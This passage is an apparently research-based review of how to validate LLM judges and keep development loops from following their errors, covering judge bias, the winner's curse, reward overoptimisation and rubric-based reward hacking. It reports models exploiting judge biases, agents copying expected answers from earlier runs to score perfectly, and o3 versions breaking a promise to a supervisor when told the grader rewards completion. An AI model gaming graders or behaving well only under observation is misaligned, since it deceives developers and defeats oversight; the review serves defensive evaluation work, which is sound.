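Recent checks of safety judges found that they both miss unsafe responses and flag safe ones. For *SARSteer* (2025), a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model had produced each response. The judge caught 183 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. If only 1% of responses were unsafe, 93% of this judge's flags would be false at the same error rates.

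The paper concludes that its measured attack success rates are upper bounds and that it probably understates the benefit of its defence. The second conclusion holds only if the judge raises false alarms equally often with and without the defence, which readers can't check because the published counts combine the two conditions. The judge tended to flag safe responses because of their topic. If the defence made the model mention that topic less, false alarms would fall along with real harm, and the paper would overstate the benefit.

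Other safety judges miss more violations than they falsely report. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' responses respect human rights, this was true of Grok, Gemini and Fanar, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed fourteen to twenty violations for every false alarm, or about five when its prompt included examples. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading some responses, mostly ones that violated human rights. Dropping these cases from the count makes the graded system look safer than it is.

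A safety judge that does well in one setting may fail in another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. Attacks often make a model produce garbled text, whereas developers usually validate their judges on clear harmful text. Researchers also use a judge validated on one model's outputs to grade another model's.

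*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are worse at spotting unsafe financial advice than explicit harm such as violence. The study used no human labels and measured only whether judges agreed with themselves and each other, so it could not detect errors they shared.

### Leniency and its exceptions

Outside safety, judges more often err by passing bad work. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was stricter. Two thirds of all errors, and at least 48% of each judge's errors, were unfinished tasks accepted as successes. A developer can target this error by requiring the judge to confirm each step, though *OSReward* did not test that remedy.

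*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluated an assistant much like the shop's, which answers students' questions about deferral policies. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. On correctness, the judge averaged 1.44 and the humans 1.24. On groundedness (whether the retrieved policy text supports the answer), the averages were close, at 1.67 and 1.63. But even on groundedness, the judge and the humans agreed only moderately on individual answers, so the judge's scores would be a poor guide to which replies need fixing.

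Two judges with similar accuracy can also make very different errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten current models difficult questions, an answer to each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the verified correct answer. The judges were right about whether the two answers matched 96.5% of the time on average. But the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting a wrong answer varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. For 553 of the 600 items, the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth, so the 96.5% counts any mistake that nearly all the judges shared as a correct verdict.

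A judge can avoid being lenient when it has a definite answer to compare with. For *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries, the judge compared the table each query returned with the correct table. It passed all 157 correct results and failed 74 of the 78 wrong ones, a true-negative rate of 95%. The actual rate may be a little lower, because the people checking the judge could see its verdicts and may have deferred to them.

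### What the judge must be shown

A judge can't detect that a reply breaks a policy it wasn't given. In an example from Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak's *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge given only the answer flagged no problems in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

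Three judges were tested, with and without the source documents, on claims that people had checked against those documents. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

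A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, where many different summaries are acceptable, a correct reference summary alone was no better than no source at all. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that are right) from the article alone. The shop's judge should therefore see the returns policy and the order record, and adding a reference reply could do more harm than good. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and most of the numerical ones failed, so the measured effects are better evidence than the theory behind them.

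A judge may also detect a fault but have no way to report it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of test conversations, the automated pass/fail check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. The rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of these notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. A developer who had validated only the judge's notes would have missed that its scores had no effect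 on the pass-or-fail result.

### Order, length and formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias score for formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share where it preferred the one in plain prose. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting could make an answer easier to read, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

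Llama and the two Gemini models preferred answers padded with filler (scores from 0.24 to 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). The order of the answers had almost no effect (at most 0.04), but the answers in that test were identical, so a judge could call a tie.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found larger order effects when the answers differed in quality. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and changed an irrelevant feature to favour the worse answer. Moving the worse answer to the first position overturned 25.4% of Kimi-K2's correct verdicts and 9.1% of o4-mini's. Making the worse answer longer and the better one shorter overturned 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

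These figures count only verdicts that went from right to wrong. Across all twelve kinds of change, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4,504 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right. Its accuracy therefore fell by only about 2 points, and much of the change in its verdicts was instability. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points. High accuracy on unaltered pairs did not guarantee resistance to such changes. Two reward models were each right on about 83% of the original pairs, but the changes overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

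Citations can sway even recent judges. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and similar decoration to one of two answers with the same content. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. An assistant that learns to write "according to section 4 of our returns policy" could raise its proxy score without applying section 4 correctly.

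### Which remedies help

Soumik compared nine ways of running each judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. One had the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Another ran the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted. A combined version used both methods and a rubric. The table shows how often each judge matched human labels on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and on about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

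| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, step by step | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
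| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |

The combined version improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 11.5 points on MT-Bench and made the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash the best judge on that benchmark, but it had no measurable effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LLMBar, running both orders made every judge less accurate, because it can produce a tie, which is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning is the safest default of these, since it never noticeably lowered agreement on either benchmark. It only partly reduced the preference for formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so it also makes sense to remove the formatting before the judge sees the answers.

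Telling the judge to ignore irrelevant features can backfire. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers that both reached the right conclusion. Only one answer in each pair had citations, and it omitted or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. With the strictest prompt, which told it to disregard citations and call a tie if both answers were correct, it chose the complete answer in 2% of pairs and called nearly all the others ties.

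That prompt was deliberately extreme, but a milder one that put correctness first also cut Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71.5% and DeepSeek V4-Flash to 79%. With the strict prompts, the judges still told right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time. A developer who tested only for citation bias and gross errors would therefore have approved these prompts and ended up with a judge that missed moderate improvements.

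Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions with two calls. The first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, evidence and any missing support, and the second compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer 97% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost of one call. The first call does some of the grading, because it notes what is missing.

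Developers can reduce leniency by combining judges so that a few objections are enough to fail an output. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their fourteen judges failed only 19.2% of invalid feedback. When four objections were enough, the panel failed 30.9% of invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of valid feedback. The largest error in a system's estimated score fell from 4.8 to 2.8 points. They needed human labels to find that four was the right number. No voting rule could have caught the 26% of invalid feedback that all fourteen judges passed.

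### Why a validation expires

Suppose 20% of the shop's replies contain obvious mistakes at first and another 10% contain subtle ones. The judge catches 90% of the bad replies with obvious mistakes and 20% of those with subtle ones, so its true-negative rate is 67%. The developer then fixes most of the obvious mistakes, so that they affect only 2% of replies, while subtle ones still affect 10%. The judge hasn't changed, but its true-negative rate is now 32%, because most of the remaining mistakes are the kind it misses. If its true-positive rate is 96%, the proxy score is 92.7%. A developer who still assumed the old error rates would calculate that 95% of replies are good, when the true figure is 88%.

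Judges trained for the purpose can also be less accurate on answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges on older models' answers to difficult maths problems. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer models solved 42% to 50%. When picking the right answer from a pair, all nine judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

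The judges in that study were small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and were trained on old answers. A large general model that grades from a prompt has no such training to become outdated. But the shift from obvious to subtle mistakes affects any judge, and it is largest when development is going well.

### A validation procedure

The developer can check the judge in eight steps, before relying on its scores.

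1. Give the people and the judge the same question and the same evidence. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, while the judges were looking for any factual error. Reviewers examined 25 apparent false alarms and found that 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear.

2. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and the code that reads the verdict. Then validate the number that will actually decide whether a version ships, since Zhang and colleagues found that the judge's scores never reached it.

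3. Sample replies from each system to be compared, and make sure the sample contains enough bad ones. If a sample has only 15 bad replies and the judge catches 5, the 95% confidence interval for the true-negative rate runs from 15% to 58%. With 33 caught out of 100, it runs from 25% to 43%.

4. If the sample deliberately includes more of the replies the judge failed, weight the counts accordingly. Suppose the judge passes 9,000 replies and fails 1,000, and the support lead grades 100 from each group. She finds 5 bad replies among those it passed and 60 among those it failed. It looks as though the judge caught 60 of 65, or 92%. But the 5 stand for 450 replies and the 60 for 600, so the true-negative rate is about 57%.

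5. Have people grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. Use different replies for this than those used to adjust the judge's prompt, or the error rates will look too good.

6. Report p and q for each system with their confidence intervals, and count missing verdicts separately. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and repairing most of these cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 to 4.8 points. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends agreement measures that correct for chance. These expose a judge that passes everything, but they also depend on how common bad replies are. A judge with p = 0.95 and q = 0.90 scores 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a common measure of this kind, when half the replies are bad, and 0.25 when 1% are.

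7. Read the disagreements, then test the judge with small changes. Swap the order of two replies, pad one with filler, remove the formatting or add a false citation, and see whether the verdict changes. Google's guidance also recommends grading the same reply several times, though this detects only random errors.

8. Decide whether the judge is good enough for the comparison at hand. If the developer cares about a three-point improvement and p + q − 1 is 0.21, the proxy score will move by about 0.6 points, and the support lead's own grades on a smaller sample may be more informative. Repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt, the assistant's model or the mix of customer questions changes, and after any large rise in the proxy score.

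## Keeping development from following the judge's mistakes

Validation shows how often the judge errs on a sample of ordinary replies. A development loop, though, keeps whatever scores highest, and that includes whatever the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

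proxy score = true quality + bias + noise

A version's measured score is the sum of its true quality, the judge's bias and noise. Bias is the judge's systematic error on that version's replies. Noise is whatever would change if the evaluation were repeated, such as a borderline verdict or an unusually easy batch of test conversations. The developer sees only the total score, so choosing the highest-scoring version selects for favorable bias and noise as well as quality.

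Training does the same with individual replies. If the judge always overrates a habit, that habit earns extra reward every time it appears, so training strengthens it. A reply that passes by luck teaches the assistant little, because the luck won't repeat.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the developer writes 20 equally good prompts for the shop's assistant, and the judge has no bias. Each prompt has a true pass rate of 80% and is scored on a separate set of 400 conversations, so the scores have a standard error of 2 points and differ only by luck. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 3.7 points better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. With four prompts, the winner would look about 2.1 points better than it is.

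Prompts differ in quality, and the judge overrates some more than others. Suppose the true pass rates of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge's bias varies by 2 points and the noise by 2 points, all independently. The prompt the judge scores highest then scores about 5.6 points above the average prompt, but only 0.6 of those points come from better quality. Bias and noise contribute 2.5 points each.

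Testing on 16 times as many conversations would cut the noise to 0.5 points. The winner's lead would then be 4.3 points, of which 0.8 would come from quality, 0.2 from luck and 3.3 from bias. So the larger test nearly removes the luck but selects more strongly for bias. Re-testing the winner on new conversations with the same judge would likewise expose a lucky score but not a biased one.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much luck inflates scores when the best candidate is kept. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. They then scored the final instruction on 600 other items. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. A program can score all three,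 so no judge's bias affected the results. With 16 test items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the 600 others. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The inflation matters most when the starting prompt is already good, because there is little real improvement to find. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction and 16 test items. In the first four runs on each of the two sorting tasks, the loop reported average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on the 600 items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. They found the same problem when they ran GEPA, a published prompt optimiser, on a program it had already optimised. With 16 items, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

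Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. Requiring statistical significance lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task, because it rejected good rewrites along with bad ones. Choosing a rewrite on half of the items and confirming it on the other half did no better than keeping the top-scoring rewrite. A developer may as well keep the top-scoring rewrite, but shouldn't trust its score.

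Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average error in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Correcting the score also doesn't show which of two close candidates is better. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the winner's curse on leaderboards, found that a correction reduces the winner's inflated score but that near-tied models remain hard to rank.

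### How true quality can fall while the score rises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on over-optimisation. It stud
ied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

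They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score could rise further before it fell.

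If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra words stop helping. A judge validated on the assistant's early replies can likewise misjudge later replies that differ from them.

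The gold standard in this experiment was a model, so the curves show when a small model's scores differ from a larger model's but not when either differs from human judgment. If both reward models overrated the same feature, the gold score would rise with the proxy score and hide the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different formula but also uses a fixed model, with 70 billion parameters, for the gold score. The rise and fall of the gold score is a useful warning, but a developer can't use either formula to calculate when to stop.

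### What happens when a rubric judge sets the reward

More recent experiments replace the trained reward model with a language model that grades by a rubric. A real judge's biases are hard to study this way because it has many at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second gave a bonus to any answer that had a particular superficial feature. The researchers rewarded the model they were training with the sum, but could subtract the bonus at any time to see the rubric score alone.

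They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either medical questions from HealthBench or an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct. Pairing each dataset with each of the four features (certain words, a fixed format, good wishes to the reader and self-praise) gave eight combinations. In six, the model came to exploit the bonus, and the proxy score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. They saw no exploitation in the other two, good wishes on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, perhaps because the training was too short.

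Where exploitation appeared, it began between steps 68 and 478. Features that were already common in successful answers tended to take over sooner. The table compares the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

| Training data | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
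|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

A likely reason is that training reinforces whatever accompanies success. Six runs are too few to establish the rule, but they show that a short trial run with no sign of exploitation is weak evidence that a longer run is safe.

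Only some benchmarks showed the damage. Training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on IFBench, a test of following checkable instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features. A developer who used only Arena-Hard for the final check would have concluded that training had done no harm.

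This setup has two weaknesses. The clean score also comes from a model judge, so it may contain biases that the researchers didn't add. The flaw they did add, a fixed bonus for one feature, is cruder than the flaws of most real judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges without adding any bias to them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass and counted how many, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

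With the weak judge, the share of new credit that the panel considered undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, the share did not grow and stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same sorts of mistakes, such as passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

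The weak judge's own score didn't show when to stop training, because it kept rising until the end, or close to it, even though the panel's score had peaked midway. On HealthBench, the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With the stronger judge, the problem was instead in the rubric. After a model was trained with this judge on medical questions, the three panel models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. When they compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

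About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should get right or avoid. The shop's rubric has a similar imbalance. The criteria for stating the 30-day limit and mentioning a warranty claim both reward extra text, and only one criterion penalises a false promise. The developer could add criteria that fail a reply for false or irrelevant statements. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but haven't tested it.

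Their reference is a panel of models, so it could share errors with the training judges, and they trained only one model per configuration. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the same three models judged differently with the rubric than without it, because differences between judges can't explain that.

### Which flaws training will find

Every judge has more flaws than a developer can fix, so it would help to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the observation that training can exploit a flaw only if the model sometimes produces the kind of answer the judge wrongly accepts. They multiply two rates that a developer can measure before training:

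exposure = share of answers that show the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

The training runs used 256 answers per step. If 2% of answers show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of them, it wrongly rewards that pattern about three times per step. If only 0.2% show another pattern and the judge accepts 90% of them, it wrongly rewards that one about once every two steps. The model will therefore probably learn the more common pattern first, even though the judge is worse at catching the rare one.

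To test this, Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted 14 kinds of answer that contained no real solution to a maths problem. They planted these patterns at different rates in the data used to prepare the starting model, then trained it with one of the judges as the only source of reward. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right flaw in only six of those runs. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that one of the two rates pointed to the wrong pattern, and exposure predicted the right one every time.

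Overall accuracy poorly predicted which judge was safe. One judge was right on 97.9% of the model's own answers and a related one on 93.3%, but when trained on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar pattern in recent research, where training may work despite random errors in the reward, but systematic errors affect the result in ways that an error rate doesn't predict.

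Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because of how the training method reinforces answers. It compares each answer with seven others to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On an easy problem, most of the answers are correct, so a wrongly accepted one gains little. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one to pass, and it then receives about 2.6 times as much reinforcement. The shop's equivalent of hard problems would be conversations where the assistant rarely gives a good reply, so the developer should check the judge's false passes there first.

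Fixing one flaw may only lead training to exploit another. In two runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that training had exploited first. Training began exploiting a different flaw just 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

The results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the planted patterns were far more common than they would naturally be. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them. Exposure also ranks only flaws that someone has thought to test. Still, the check takes little effort. The shop's developer could take a few thousand replies, list their habits, such as naming a section of the returns policy, and measure how often the judge wrongly passes replies with each habit.

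### A field report from prompt optimisation

A development loop can go wrong without any training. Wahi's field report describes several such failures in loops where one language model, the optimiser, rewrites the prompts.

In one case, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a prompt optimiser replaced the entire rubric in its prompt with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without ratings, and the evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for each one. Human ratings tended to be closer to 3 than to the scattered 4s and 5s the judge had given before, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric. The failure was discovered only when a person inspected the result.

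In another case, an agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms and wrote a prompt that put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

A wrong label did more lasting damage. A data-processing error had marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting that they were missing. The optimiser treated the correct report as a failure and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In an ordinary evaluation, the wrong label would only have lowered the score by one point, but here it also made the agent worse.

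Wahi also found that agents had scored perfectly on a set of 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers from stored results of earlier runs. Without access to those results, the score was 68.1%. A mistake in writing one case revealed the copying. Its expected answer flagged an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, and the agents had passed it. Wahi now adds such impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

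Only one of these failures, the favoured terms, came from exploiting a judge's preferences. The stripped-down prompt won because of how the software handled missing ratings, the rules were deleted because of a bad label, and the perfect scores came from leaked answers. A better judge would not have prevented those three, so a developer has to protect every step from test case to final score.

Improving the judge's prompt was also difficult. Tuning it on 15 code directories brought exact agreement with the reference scores to 80%, but the same prompt reached only 51.9% on the full set of 54. Wahi tried five changes to the original prompt, which had 46.3% agreement on the full set. Four rewrote or extended the instructions, and none of these improved agreement. The fifth made the judge give its reasons before its score and reached 51.9%.

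Wahi presents this last change as a gain of 9.3 points, measured from the previous round, which was the worst of the six. Compared with the original prompt, the gain is 5.6 points, or three directories out of 54. The change is also the best of several attempts, so the winner's curse applies to it too. Asking for reasons first is still sensible, since Soumik's larger comparison found that step-by-step reasoning never noticeably lowered a judge's agreement with people, but the field report adds little to the evidence for it.

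The rest of the report needs similar caution. It is one author's account of their own systems. All the models come from a single family, each measurement was run once, and each test set has between 9 and 100 cases. Because a model labelled most of the code directories, the agreement figures mainly compare one model with another. The failures are convincing examples because each has a clear mechanism, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

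### Models that learn to follow the grader

Training may also teach a model to infer what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than exploiting one flaw. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's preferences from the developers' in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences, then compared how the two copies behaved.

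They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what the documents said the grader rewards.

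The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions were more likely than earlier ones to follow the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and the leadership, behaviour changed much less over the run. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests but weaker and mixed on the other two.

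These tests involve coding tasks and an automated code grader, so they don't show that a support assistant would learn to follow a language model judge. But they raise a problem that a more accurate judge can't solve: if an assistant behaves well because a situation resembles grading, its score on staged tests may not predict how it treats real customers. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could score highly on safety evaluations and behave differently without oversight. The shop's developer should therefore also grade a sample of real conversations and compare what the assistant told customers with what the order system recorded.

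### Warning signs and safeguards

One warning sign is a proxy score that rises quickly while replies become longer or more alike. Another is improvement only on criteria that are easy to satisfy by adding text. In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that require something to be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those covering accuracy and things to avoid. An average over all criteria hides this difference, so the developer should plot the two groups separately.

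It also helps to compare the highest-scoring replies from early and late in development. A single reply full of policy citations may look fine, and the problem becomes obvious only when every late reply has them. Wang and colleagues built an agent that makes such comparisons in training logs. Without access to the clean score, it estimated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six runs and was off by 82 steps in the other. Two monitors that checked the model's reasoning one step at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

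If the developer uses an unrelated judge for the final score, a widening gap between the two judges' scores is another warning sign that the assistant is adapting to the tuning judge. Agreement between them is less informative, because both may overrate the same things, as the Arena-Hard result suggests. The second judge stays useful only as long as the developer doesn't use its scores to choose versions. If the shop spends ten rounds picking whichever version satisfies both judges, it has in effect tuned to both and no longer has an independent final score.

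Some requirements can be checked without a judge. A program can read the order date and fail any reply that promises a refund after day 30, even if the judge passes it. Other simple checks protect the evaluation itself by confirming that the rubric is still in the prompt, that every conversation has a readable verdict, and that a missing verdict is counted as missing rather than as an average score. Wahi lets such checks overrule the language model that reviews each proposed prompt, and never the reverse. Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the model's review and then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

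Mechanical checks catch only the problems they were written to catch. A rule that reverses any change that lowers the score would have kept the prompt with the favoured terms, because that prompt raised the score. Holding out test cases doesn't solve this either if the same judge grades them. On Wahi's largest set, one round of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The similar gains suggest that the optimiser had not memorised cases, but a prompt that exploited the judge could also have produced them.

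The shop could also include an impossible test case, in which a customer asks for a confirmation code that appears nowhere in the assistant's data and the expected answer is an invented code. If the assistant passes, either the answers have leaked or the judge is passing replies it should fail. The developer should leave this case out of the score that guides the loop, or the optimiser may start searching for ways to pass it. The test can miss a leak, since an agent could copy the other answers and still fail the impossible case.

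The most direct safeguard is to have people grade fresh replies throughout development and to stop when their grades stop rising, even if the proxy score is still going up. In each round, the support lead could grade 200 new replies from the current version and 200 from the last accepted one, without knowing which is which. If about 80% of replies pass, the standard error of the difference is 4 percentage points, so one round without a gain is weak evidence that progress has stopped. If the proxy score has gained ten points over several rounds and her grades haven't changed, the developer should go back to the earlier version and look for what the judge is overrating.

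Her grades can guide these decisions, but the developer shouldn't then publish them as the final result. Selecting the version she graded highest inflates that version's score, just as selecting the version the judge scored highest does. The published figure has to come from the holdout set, which played no part in these choices.

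## Using a strong model in place of human experts in research

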